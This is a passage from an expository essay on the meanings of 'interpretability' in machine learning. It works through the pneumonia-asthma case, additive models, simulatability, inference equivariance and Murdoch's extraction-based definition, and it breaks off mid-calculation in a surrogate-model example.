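# What "interpretability" means in machine learning, and whether it covers data as well as models

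## Models, data and the world as things to be interpreted

In machine learning, interpretability usually means that people can understand what a model computes and why it gives one output rather than another. Many authors call this "explainability". Researchers also use "interpretability" for extracting knowledge from a model and, more recently, for using a model to explain a dataset. A paper can switch between these uses without readers noticing, and a claim that is correct under one may be unsupported under another. Whether the word covers data as well as models is therefore only partly a question of vocabulary.

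### What training connects

In the 1990s, researchers on a University of Pittsburgh project tried to find which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. They built several computer programs that use what doctors find around the time of admission to predict a patient's risk of death. The case is now a common example in writing on interpretability.

A *dataset* is a finite collection of recorded examples. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each row holds 46 findings about one patient, such as age, blood pH and whether the patient has asthma, and one outcome: whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days. About 11% of the patients did.

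A *model* is a function, fitted to data, that turns inputs into outputs, and *training* is the process of fitting it. Here the inputs are a patient's findings and the output is that patient's risk of death. One model that Cooper and colleagues compared was a small neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program fed in patients' findings, compared the network's output with what had happened (1 for death, 0 for survival), and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. The program went through the data from 9,847 patients 20,000 times, which took about a day. The researchers held back the data from the other 4,352 patients to test the trained network.

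The *data-generating process* is whatever in the world produced the rows. It includes the disease, the doctors who decide whom to admit, the treatment that follows, and the people who write up the chart. Statisticians describe it with a probability distribution, which gives how often each combination of findings and outcome would occur. Sometimes they add causal relationships, which determine what would happen if somebody intervened.

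Training reaches this process only through the dataset, which can misrepresent it. The pneumonia records leave out patients whom doctors sent home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model fitted to these records had therefore learned the risk of dying as an inpatient, while the project's aim was to identify who would be safe as an outpatient. The company that compiled the records also entered zero both for normal readings and for readings missing from the chart.

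### Interpretable by design, or interpreted afterwards

Modellers can restrict a model's form in advance so that people can understand it, which makes it *interpretable by design*. Alternatively, they can train whatever model predicts well and analyse it afterwards without changing it, which is *post hoc interpretation*.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, took the first route with the same 14,199 patients. Their model is a sum:

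log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a term for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of findings. The left-hand side is the log odds of death, called the risk score. A doctor can view each of the 56 terms as a graph or a heat map. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so a value below zero lowers the risk relative to the baseline. In an invented example, a term worth −0.2 would lower a patient's risk from 10% to roughly 8.3%.

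Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretable machine learning* that restricting a model's form can reduce its accuracy, but it did not visibly do so here. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients who died above patients who survived (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), the additive model scored 0.857 and a random forest, which is much less readable, scored 0.846.

Interpretability by design is also a matter of degree. Another of the Pittsburgh programs learned if-then rules, such as one predicting that a patient under 23 with adequate blood oxygen will survive. A single rule like this is easy to read, but the finished models had between 90 and 427 rules. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

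The neural network has to be interpreted post hoc, since nobody can read 600 weights. An analyst might run the same patient's record through it twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the outputs, or fit a second, simpler model that imitates the network near one patient. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) observe in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that if the imitation is poor, conclusions drawn from it will be wrong even when the original model fits the data well.

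### The asthma finding is three claims

On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, the opposite of what doctors believe. According to Caruana and colleagues, the project then decided not to use its neural networks on real patients, although they were its most accurate models. The project could fix the asthma problem but worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Two decades later, the additive model also had a negative asthma term.

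Caruana and colleagues explain that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that it brought their risk below other pneumonia patients'. All this is better treated as three separate claims, though people tend to retell it as one discovery.

**The model lowers the risk score for asthma.** This is a claim about a function. Anyone with the model can check it by looking at the asthma graph, and no fact about patients could refute it. But the asthma term, which is negative, does not give the model's whole response to asthma. One of the other 45 findings is a count of the patient's diseases, and asthma is among the ten diseases counted. Switching asthma on for an otherwise healthy patient therefore also moves the count from zero to one, which raises the score in this model. For the neural networks, the researchers inferred the claim instead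 of observing it, reasoning that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks must have found it too.

The claim that asthmatic patients in the records died less often is about the dataset, and counting rows would settle it. Caruana and colleagues state that the pattern is there, but they report neither the number of asthmatic patients nor their death rate. The model's negative asthma term doesn't establish the pattern, because it describes what asthma adds to the score after the other terms are accounted for, while the death rate also reflects how asthmatics differ from other patients in age and other respects. Asthmatics could have a low death rate without an asthma term if they were mostly young, or a high one despite a negative term if they were mostly old.

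**Asthmatics died less often because they received more intensive care.** This is a claim about causes in the world. The dataset can't be used to confirm it, because Cooper and colleagues list no variable for treatment or intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for it either. The explanation is plausible and may well be right, but some papers state it more strongly than others. Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics "usually" went to intensive care, while Murdoch and colleagues write that all of them received aggressive treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives the treatment as the "likely" reason, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) gives it only as a possible one. The same additive model also predicts lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that earlier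 or more aggressive care explains this, and they ask for further investigation.

One way to check the explanation would be to record the treatment, add it to the inputs and retrain the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* predicts that asthma by itself would then probably raise the risk. This is only a forecast, and even a reversed sign would be weaker evidence than an experiment.

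Which claim matters depends on what the model is used for. The negative asthma term may be good for predicting deaths among inpatients who receive the care of 1988, but it is dangerous for deciding whom to send home. Lipton adds that if the model were used this way, asthmatics would get less aggressive treatment and the pattern it had learned would no longer hold. Caruana and colleagues propose to repair the model by setting the term to zero or redrawing it as positive, which would change what the model does but not the records or the reasons why people died.

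### A property and an activity

Interpretability is a property that a model can have even if nobody ever looks at it, whereas interpreting a model is an activity whose result can be wrong. Post hoc methods exist so that people can interpret models that lack this property, and someone can still misread a fully interpretable model.

Both senses can have the model, the dataset or the world as their object:

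| Object | Property | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A person can follow the sum of 56 terms | Someone reads the asthma graph and reports a negative term |
| Dataset | A reader knows what every column and code stands for | Someone discovers how the hospitals' heart rates were coded |
| World | The process is simple enough for people to state | Someone concludes that intensive care saved asthmatic patients |

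The heart-rate entry comes from the additive model, whose graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues went back to the data and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range, because normal and missing rates had both been entered as zero. By interpreting the model, they had learned how heart rates were recorded, but nothing about hearts.

Authors seldom say whether they mean interpreting the model, the data or the world. Allen and colleagues use one definition to cover insights into the data, the learned model or its output. Caruana and colleagues describe their models as "a window into the data and prediction problem" but warn in the same passage against reading them causally.

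### What would count as being right

The choice of what to interpret determines what evidence can show that an interpretation is correct. An interpretation of the model has to match the model, which can be tested by changing inputs and watching outputs, without new patients. An interpretation of the dataset has to match its records, and a simple count may be enough to check this without a model. An interpretation of the world has to hold for patients outside the records and, if it names a cause, for what would happen under a different treatment.

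In the additive model, for example, the risk jumps at an age of about 67, jumps again at about 86, and falls above 100. The model does behave this way, but Caruana and colleagues think the fall is probably not real, since very few of the patients were over 95 and the error bars there are wide. They suggest that the jump at 67 may come from retirement, which may have changed people's insurance and how soon they sought care. They consider that the jump at 86 may arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or may be an artefact of the model. The graph alone cannot show which explanation is right. Training on another sample, as they propose for the jump at 86, could show that a jump was a fluke, but a jump that appeared again might still come from something nobody recorded. *GAM Changer* (2021), which discusses the same age curve, concludes that finding the true effect of age would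 need further causal experiments and analysis.

People can confuse whether a graph describes a model accurately with whether it is right about medicine. A doctor who rejects the asthma graph as a description of the model because asthma is dangerous is mistaken, since the model does contain that term. It is also a mistake to accept a medical conclusion just because the graph describes the model faithfully.

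Researchers are divided among four positions on what "interpretability" means. One is that interpretability is a person's understanding of a model, so an interpretation has to be accurate about the model. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using a model to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Some researchers who work with language models now aim to explain the dataset itself. Lipton argues that no single definition will do because the word refers to more than one concept.

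## Interpretability as a person's understanding of a model

People who hold the first position want to understand the fitted function, and they consider an interpretation right if it matches what that function does. Insurance pricing shows the appeal of this view. A customer pays whatever premium the pricing model computes, even if the model is wrong about the customer's risk. A regulator who asks why two neighbours pay different premiums therefore needs an explanation of the pricing function. An account of past claims would help the regulator judge whether the difference is fair, but would not explain it.

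People also interpret models to find mistakes in them. For example, the additive pneumonia model predicts that risk falls above the age of 100, which is doubtful. An interpretation of a model can be correct even if the model is wrong about patients.

### Definitions that name an audience

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) quote this as a commonly cited view in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. The definition specifies that the explanation is for a human but not what is being explained, so on its own it could apply to a model, a dataset or a disease. Molnar (2020), whom Laub and colleagues also quote, specifies the behaviour and predictions of machine learning systems.

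*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) discusses three more definitions. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Biran and Cotton (2017) require that a person be able to understand the system's operations. For Miller (2019), a system is more interpretable the better an observer understands what caused its decisions.

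A person can meet one of these standards and fail another, although Barbiero and colleagues treat them as informal versions of one idea. A nurse who has noticed that a program flags nearly everyone over 80 can predict most of its results without knowing any of its operations. An engineer can know every operation in a neural network and still have to run it to learn its output. Someone might also know which finding caused a high risk score without being able to predict the score.

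Laub and colleagues repeat the common criticism that broad definitions like these are too subjective to settle disagreements. Anyone can explain in understandable terms how neural networks work in general: they multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and repeat. A loose reading of the definitions would therefore make every neural network interpretable, yet people widely regard them as black boxes because what each one has learned is so complex.

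They let experts in each field set the requirements. By their definition, an interpretable pricing model meets domain-specific requirements that make cause and effect within the model transparent and easy for people to understand. It should show exactly how each rating factor, such as a driver's age, changes the output, and which factors interact and how. It should also rank the factors by importance and leave out those with little effect. Laub and colleagues built a model that uses a separate small neural network for each factor and each interacting pair, much as the additive pneumonia model has a separate term for each. A reader can plot what each small network does without understanding its weights, and the definition does not require anyone to know what every parameter means.

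They start from a formula that they adapt from Rudin and colleagues (2022), in which a modeller looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + C · penalty(f), subject to constraint(f)

The first term measures how badly f fits the n training records. The penalty grows as f becomes harder to interpret, the constraint rules out some functions altogether, and C sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up for interpretability. Only the first term uses the records, so this formulation treats interpretability as a property of the function. For example, a program could count the rating factors a model uses without reading any policyholder's record.

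### Simulatability

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's standard is close to *simulatability*, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input. Simulating the additive pneumonia model is tedious but easy with a calculator. A doctor would read one value off each of its 56 graphs and heat maps, add them to the baseline, and turn the total s into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of −2 gives a risk of about 12%.

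The same doctor could in principle also simulate the Pittsburgh neural network by working through its 600 or so weights by hand. Simulatability would hardly distinguish the two models if a person only had to get the right answer eventually, so the distinction depends on the word "efficiently". How fast the simulation must be depends on the person and the task.

To test simulatability with people, an experimenter would show participants the model or an explanation of it, give them new inputs, and ask them to predict the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even if the patient's actual outcome was different. A control group should see the same inputs without the explanation, because people can often guess what a sensible model will do. For example, even without seeing a graph, most doctors would expect the model to give a high score to a very old patient with low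 blood pressure.

Cases where the model contradicts participants' beliefs are the most informative. Doctors who have understood the graph, for example, will get the sign of the asthma term right, even though relying on their medical knowledge would lead them to the wrong answer. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, accept that user studies could in principle refute a claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

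Participants could do well on such a test without learning a general rule, which is usually what someone wants when they ask how a model works. If the model were a look-up table with a row for every possible input, for example, participants would only have to find the right row.

### Structure without scientific content

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) propose a definition that starts from the model's form. They treat a model as a fixed function f_θ(x), with input x and parameters θ. *Interpretability* concerns whether we can understand the model's inner workings, either by telling what f or its parts represent or by describing roughly how the outputs depend on the inputs and parameters. *Explainability* is the further step of mapping that interpretation onto existing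 scientific knowledge.

Other authors distinguish the two terms differently. Laub and colleagues use "explainability" for post hoc methods and "interpretability" for models that are interpretable by design. Gambhir and colleagues say both properties can come from design or from later analysis.

Their main example is Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two masses as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

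The measured value of G in Newton's law of gravitation is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. Gambhir and colleagues point out that the law would be just as interpretable if G were 1.0. Its predictions would be wrong about our world, because gravity would be about 15 billion times stronger. But a reader could still see from the law's form alone that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, that doubling G doubles the force, that closed orbits are possible, and that the formula becomes unreliable as the distance r approaches zero. For this reason they call interpretability "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic".

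The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia model. If its builders redraw the asthma term as positive, as they proposed, its predictions for patients with asthma will change, but the graph will be no easier or harder to read.

Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that some parameter values, particularly zero, make a model simpler. They argue that a statement such as "this model would simplify if the parameter were zero" is still about structure, because it is true whatever the parameter's actual value. This concession is bigger than it looks, because people often understand a large network by finding out which parts they can ignore, and that depends on the values. A later section covers whether the data-agnostic claim holds in such cases.

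Distinguishing interpretability from explainability is useful when a formula is clear but its meaning is not. Astronomers use empirical functions to describe how the density of a dark matter halo varies with distance from its centre, and often calibrate the parameters to simulations. They know the functional form and how each parameter changes the curve, so the model is interpretable, but they cannot explain why haloes have that density profile.

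In an invented example, a program that searches for equations fits gravitational data with the potential V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³. A physicist of Newton's time could easily read this formula, but would need more than the formula to decide whether the extra term came from a poor choice of simplicity measure, was a reason to distrust the model, or meant that Newton's theory was incomplete.

Gambhir and colleagues regard *mechanistic interpretability* as a major part of interpretability as they define it. Researchers in this field try to break a network's computation down into basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits (small groups of connected parts that do a recognisable job). They aim to find out what the network does, not only what information it contains.

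Suppose physicists have trained a network on collider data and want to know whether it uses the mass of a jet, a spray of particles from a collision. They can probe the network by training a second, simple model to predict the mass from one of the network's internal layers. If the second model succeeds, the layer contains information about mass. But the network may not use that information, so the result does not establish how it reaches its output. If the second model fails, the layer may still contain the information, because the second model may have been trained badly.

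In judging interpretability, Gambhir and colleagues consider a model's form, but also whether users can query the model, whether its parameters and code are public, whether anyone has documented the training, and whether others could reproduce it. On their account, people cannot interpret a model they have no access to, however simple its mechanism. An insurer's secret pricing formula with two terms would thus be interpretable to the insurer but not to its customers.

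Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret. They compare deep networks with open code to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could predict in principle but not in practice. They also cite a study by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) in which people performed poorly at interpreting formal specifications of algorithms, so an explicit and simple-looking form does not guarantee that a reader will understand it.

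### Inference equivariance

Barbiero and colleagues think that informal definitions give designers too little guidance on how to build an interpretable model, and they offer a formal one. It uses three functions. The model m turns inputs into outputs. The function h represents the user's own inference. The translation τ puts the model's inputs and outputs into terms that the user understands. The model is interpretable for this user, through this translation, if every possible input x satisfies

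τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left-hand side, the model runs and someone translates its output. On the right-hand side, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer. Both sides must give the same result, a condition Barbiero and colleagues call *inference equivariance*.

Their example is a function that takes two yes-or-no features of a written digit, either 0 or 1. In the translation, X₁ means "is it a one?", X₂ means "is it red?" and the output Y means "is it even?". They list the function's output for three of the four possible inputs. The last row below adds the fourth.

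| Input (X₁, X₂) | Model's output | Output, translated | Input, translated | User's inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | even | not a one, red | even |
| (0, 0) | 1 | even | not a one, not red | even |
| (1, 0) | 0 | not even | a one, not red | not even |
| (1, 1) | not listed | unknown | a one, red | not even |

In the first row, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user is told that the digit is red and not a one, and concludes that it is a zero and therefore even. The routes also agree in the second and third rows.

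The fourth row matters because the definition covers every possible input. The function might be 1 − X₁, which ignores colour and gives 0 for a red 1, as the user expects. It might equally be 1 − X₁(1 − X₂), which gives the same outputs in the first three rows but classifies a red 1 as even. The user can't tell from those three rows which function the model uses. If it uses the second, the model is only *partially interpretable* for this user. Barbiero and colleagues allow for such cases by treating interpretability as a matter of degree.

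The definition leaves open what kind of knowledge h represents. In the parity example, the user relies on arithmetic, so the test shows that the model agrees with what the user knows about numbers. A doctor who relied on medical knowledge with the pneumonia model would infer that asthma raises the risk. The routes would then disagree on any patient for whom the asthma term determines the model's output, and the model would count as less interpretable because it conflicts with medicine. A doctor who had studied the graphs could instead infer what the model will output, and the routes would agree.

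The second reading fits the rest of the paper better. Barbiero and colleagues present their definition as a formal version of the idea that a user can predict a method's results, and they describe the scientific method as a way to find a suitable h and τ for an unknown function. The model-centred view also depends on the second reading, because on the first, a model could become more interpretable just by being changed to match what its user already believes.

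### Every function is interpretable to someone

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle. The equation holds whenever τ changes nothing and h is the same function as m, because both sides are then m(x). A neural network with a trillion weights is therefore interpretable to a user who can compute the same function, such as an exact copy of the network.

The definition therefore excludes no model until someone specifies the user. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this when they add that not every user will easily understand every interpretable function. But their equation leaves out ease of understanding. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo wanted users to predict results "correctly and efficiently", whereas the equation requires only correct predictions, so a person who spends a week on the network's arithmetic satisfies it as well as one who sees the answer at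 once.

The translation τ needs restricting too. If it turned every output into the word "answered", a user who always replied "answered" would satisfy the equation for any model. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require τ to be *sound*, meaning that it preserves concepts. They define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects, where the set of objects contains everything that all the sentences are true of, and the set of sentences contains every sentence true of all the objects. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as *unum* ("one") is not, because some red things are not ones.

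Even soundness does not determine what a model's internal concepts mean. In another example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model's concepts carry the Latin names for zero and one, but the names are reversed. A translation that swaps them back still leads to the right answer about parity, so checking outputs would reveal nothing odd. They conclude that choosing which translation to use requires further information.

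### The number of cases to check

Checking the equation directly requires going through every input. Two binary features give four inputs, and D binary features give 2ᴰ, so each extra feature doubles the work. If all 46 findings in the pneumonia records were yes-or-no questions, there would be about 7 × 10¹³ possible patients. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Checking only the training examples is feasible, but, as the red 1 showed, agreement on some inputs does not guarantee agreement on the rest.

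This limit on checking by trial matters less when someone can read the function. A person who sees the formula 1 − X₁ knows that colour makes no difference without trying every colour. Similarly, if we know that a function of 46 yes-or-no inputs adds up one term per input, we can determine it completely from 47 trials, one with every answer "no" and one for each single "yes". Anyone who wants to verify their understanding of a model therefore has a strong reason to prefer interpretability by design.

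For models without such a form, Barbiero and colleagues propose to check a few concepts in place of many raw features. Ten binary concepts would need at most 1,024 rows, even if they summarised thousands of pixels. The summary must not lose anything relevant, so they require a *lossless latent space*: a set of K concepts C, with K much smaller than D, such that

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X)

They also require that, once the concepts are known, no remaining feature adds information about the output. They prove that a check can take fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if such concepts exist and the translation is sound. The proof counts the rows of a table, so it does not account for savings from knowing the function's form in advance.

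Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The formula sums over all combinations of x and y, and every p in it is a probability, so it can't be computed until someone specifies how often each input occurs. For example, take the function 1 − X₁(1 − X₂), which labels a red 1 as even, and suppose the only concept is X₁, whether the digit is a one.

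| Inputs that occur, equally often | Information in both features | Information in X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| All except a red 1 | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

The function is the same in both rows. If red 1s never occur, X₁ loses no information, the condition holds, and the user can ignore colour. If red 1s are as common as the other digits, X₁ loses more than half of the information and the condition fails. A user who had learned to ignore colour would also be wrong about the first red 1 to appear.

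Inference equivariance itself does not depend on how inputs are distributed, since it requires agreement on every possible input, however rare. But the method for making it checkable requires a distribution of inputs, which in practice researchers would have to estimate from a dataset.

### What the Standard Interpretable Model adds

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a 2026 paper by some of the same authors, restores the limits on the user that the equation left out. Its title alludes to the standard model of particle physics and refers to a theory of how to design interpretable models. The theory assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. It states three premises about what makes a model interpretable for such a user and turns each into a mathematical constraint that a model can satisfy or violate.

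The first premise is that each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. The test for this compares order rather than exact scores. If the user judges one apple to be larger than another, the model must also give the first apple a higher score for size.

They tried the idea on three systems that process both images and text: CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2. They took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies with more and more red in them, and checked which of any two copies each system rated as redder. The systems disagreed with each other in most cases and often departed from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also give inconsistent answers when the same two images swapped places. The researchers then matched each image to the nearest of several reference images in Moondream2's internal representation and sorted the images by those matches, which recovered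 the correct order perfectly. The representation therefore contained the information about redness, and the mistakes probably arose in turning it into an answer. The experiment covers only one colour and simple images, but it shows that a system can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way.

The second premise is that the output must depend only on the shared concepts, so a change to the input that leaves every concept the same must also leave the output the same. A score from 0 to 1 measures violations by comparing the directions in which small changes to the input move the output with the directions in which they move the concepts. A score of 0 means the concepts account for all of the output's sensitivity, and 1 means they account for none.

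This measure can also be used to examine *chain-of-thought* explanations, the reasoning that a language model writes out alongside its answer. Qwen2.5's scores were consistently above 0.8, which means that, on this measure, most of what influenced the next word was not in the written explanation, although a reader might find the explanation convincing. The measure only concerns small changes, so it does not prove that the written steps had no influence.

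Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 human-supervised concepts built into it, did much better, and its violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts. The paper acknowledges that a person would still struggle to inspect 500 concepts. Cutting the number to 16 made the output depend on exactly those 16, but it also made the model's predictions worse.

The third premise answers the objection about efficiency: the model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can reason about. The authors describe such functions by what leaves them unchanged. A linear function f, for example, satisfies

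f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every concept value c and every step δ. Its value at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side. For f(c) = c², the average is c² + δ², so the equation fails. A user who can follow only straight-line relationships could demand a model that passes this test. The authors place simulatability under this premise, along with the ability to understand a model part by part. Lipton, by contrast, treats these as separate notions that can conflict.

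The authors also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. To support this, they trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts, and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. Most of that gap closed when they added a *residual*, a second component that uses information outside the concepts and was trained so that it could not affect what the concept component learned.

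The paper's abstract describes the result as matching ordinary models, which is a stronger claim than closing most of the gap. A more basic problem is that the fluency depends on a component that the concepts do not explain, since perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concept-only model when the residual was switched off. If an input change can affect the residual without changing any of the concepts, the combined output violates the second premise. The experiment shows that an interpretable component can sit inside an accurate model and keep much of its influence over the output, but not that a person who understands the concepts can predict what the whole model will write.

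According to the paper, whether a model meets a given set of premises is a formal question that needs no user study, but choosing the premises does call for studies with people because the choice depends on the user. This division is reasonable, but it makes the formal results relevant only to the extent that the premises are true of real users. The experiments on Steerling and the story models measure constraints, prediction and responses to intervention, not whether people can simulate the models.

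Designers may also use data to enforce the premises. They can add a penalty for violations during training, averaged over the training examples. In the paper's controlled experiments, the premises then held only roughly, and only for inputs like those in training. Designers can instead build the premises into the model's form. This works for the second and third premises, since a model that receives only concepts cannot respond to anything else, and a linear formula remains linear for every input. For the first premise, the proposed design uses objects that people have already scored and looks for a direction along which the scores rise. The proof covers only pairs of training objects, so it does not guarantee that the model and the user will agree about objects that nobody has scored.

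## Interpretability as knowledge extracted through a model

Murdoch and colleagues proposed a definition of interpretable machine learning that treats interpretation as a way of getting knowledge out of a model. The definition covers a customer who may want to understand an insurer's pricing model because it sets her premium. It also covers a biologist who trains a model on genetic data to learn about genes, and who usually has no interest in the model itself.

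### Two wordings of one definition

Murdoch and colleagues, in a January 2019 preprint, define interpretable machine learning as using machine-learning models to extract relevant knowledge about "domain relationships contained in data". The journal version, *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), published that October, defines it as extracting relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". In both versions, knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

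The October wording changes the model from a tool for learning about data, as it was in January, to the source of the knowledge. It also no longer requires the relationships to belong to a domain such as medicine, and it includes relationships that the model learned, whether or not they hold in the data. Neither text explains the change. The introduction to the journal version still describes interpretations as knowledge about domain relationships in data, so the researchers may not have changed their minds.

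The added words cover audits, in which people examine a model to learn about the model itself. The preprint already contained audits that fitted its own definition badly. In one, a chart shows how much each input contributed to a prediction that a "Mr. Z" would be arrested, and race has the largest score. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the classifier discriminates by race. This conclusion is about the classifier and would hold even if race and arrest were unrelated in the records.

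A model can even learn the opposite of a relationship in the original data. Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* mentions developers who switch the target classes by mistake. Suppose that older patients in a hospital's records died more often, but someone swapped the codes for "died" and "survived" before training. The model would then predict a lower risk of death for older patients. An analyst who notices this has found a relationship that exists in the model but not in the original records, which is valuable because it exposes the bug.

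The phrase "from a machine-learning model" excludes knowledge that people get in other ways. For example, someone who counts the deaths among patients with asthma learns about a relationship in the data without a model. Murdoch and colleagues want to exclude such work because they consider interpreting data in general hardly different from data science and applied statistics. The definition also excludes general knowledge of how an algorithm learns, since people can get it from a textbook. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, likewise note that people do not usually count this knowledge as interpretable machine learning, because it does not depend on any trained model.

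The boundary is hard to draw exactly because Murdoch and colleagues also use "model" for algorithms. One of their examples is a program that breaks images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos into 21 recurring patterns, which biologists can view as regions that precede organs. The program predicts no outcome, so its result is close to a summary of the images, but the result counts as interpretable machine learning because a fitted model produced it. Statisticians can also treat a simple average as a fitted model, though, and the definition sets no minimum complexity for a model. The boundary matters more when a language model processes the dataset, as in a 2024 extension of the definition that the next section covers.

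### Two links and an audience

A model's interpretation provides knowledge about data only if the model has learned a relationship in the data and the interpretation accurately describes what the model learned. Murdoch and colleagues have a criterion for each of these conditions and a third for the audience.

*Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Researchers usually estimate it by testing predictions on records held back from training. Murdoch and colleagues add that the test records must resemble the population of interest, since results from one hospital may not apply to others. They also note that a good average can hide a high error rate in one class. *Ideal algorithms in healthcare* therefore says that a clinician should give a prediction less weight if the patient belongs to a class for which the algorithm makes unusually many errors.

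Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has found stable relationships. Murdoch and colleagues discuss a list of seven if-then rules, derived from the records of 12,586 patients, for predicting whether someone with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, will have a stroke within a year. The first rule assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side of the body. The list predicts competitively and is easy to read, but the rules can change significantly when someone retrains the model. The journal version adds a warning, missing from the preprint, that this instability is a problem for anyone who wants knowledge about the underlying dataset, though the list can still help people who want to understand the model itself.

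*Descriptive accuracy* is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation can look convincing and still have poor descriptive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues cite evidence that many popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image give similar results for a trained network and for one with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so similar results for both are poor evidence of what the trained network learned.

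*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) turns this criterion into three formal requirements for classifiers that output probabilities. The weakest is roughly that every feature in the explanation must have a basis in the model. The paper proves that two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can violate all three, and its experiments found that violations are common in practice. It also presents an explanation method that meets all three by construction. This proves that the requirements are achievable, but not that they capture everything people mean by a faithful explanation.

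*Relevancy* is whether an interpretation gives its audience insight into the problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genetic model. Murdoch and colleagues say that these interpretations should be consistent, so whether an interpretation is true doesn't depend on its audience.

The purpose also determines how much each kind of accuracy matters. When people audit a model for fairness, descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy. Other people interpret a model only to make it predict better. In a competition to forecast water supply, Molnar found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the model's most important input. He then tried other sources of snow data, which helped improve the forecasts.

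*Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* adds two earlier steps to these two links: the raw data must contain the desired information without bias, and the preparation of the data must preserve it. These steps matter because testing on held-back records can miss problems in the data. In the pneumonia records, such testing would not have revealed the ambiguous zeros for heart rate, because the held-back records used the same code.

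### How errors in the two links combine

In an invented example, a model correctly predicts for 80 of 100 patients whether they will return to hospital within a month. Nobody can read the model, so an analyst trains a small decision tree to imitate it. The tree is a *surrogate*, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. It learns only from the model's outputs, not from what happened to the patients, and it gives the same answer as the model for 90 of the 100. How often is the tree right about the patients?

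Let d be the number of patients for whom the model is wrong and the tree disagrees with it. The totals then determine every other number:

| | Tree agrees with model | Tree disagrees with model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 70 + d | 10 − d | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 20 − d | d | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The tree is right when it agrees with a correct model. It is also right when it disagrees with a wrong one, because there are only two possible answers. The number of patients it gets right is therefore

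(70 + d) + d = 70 + 2d

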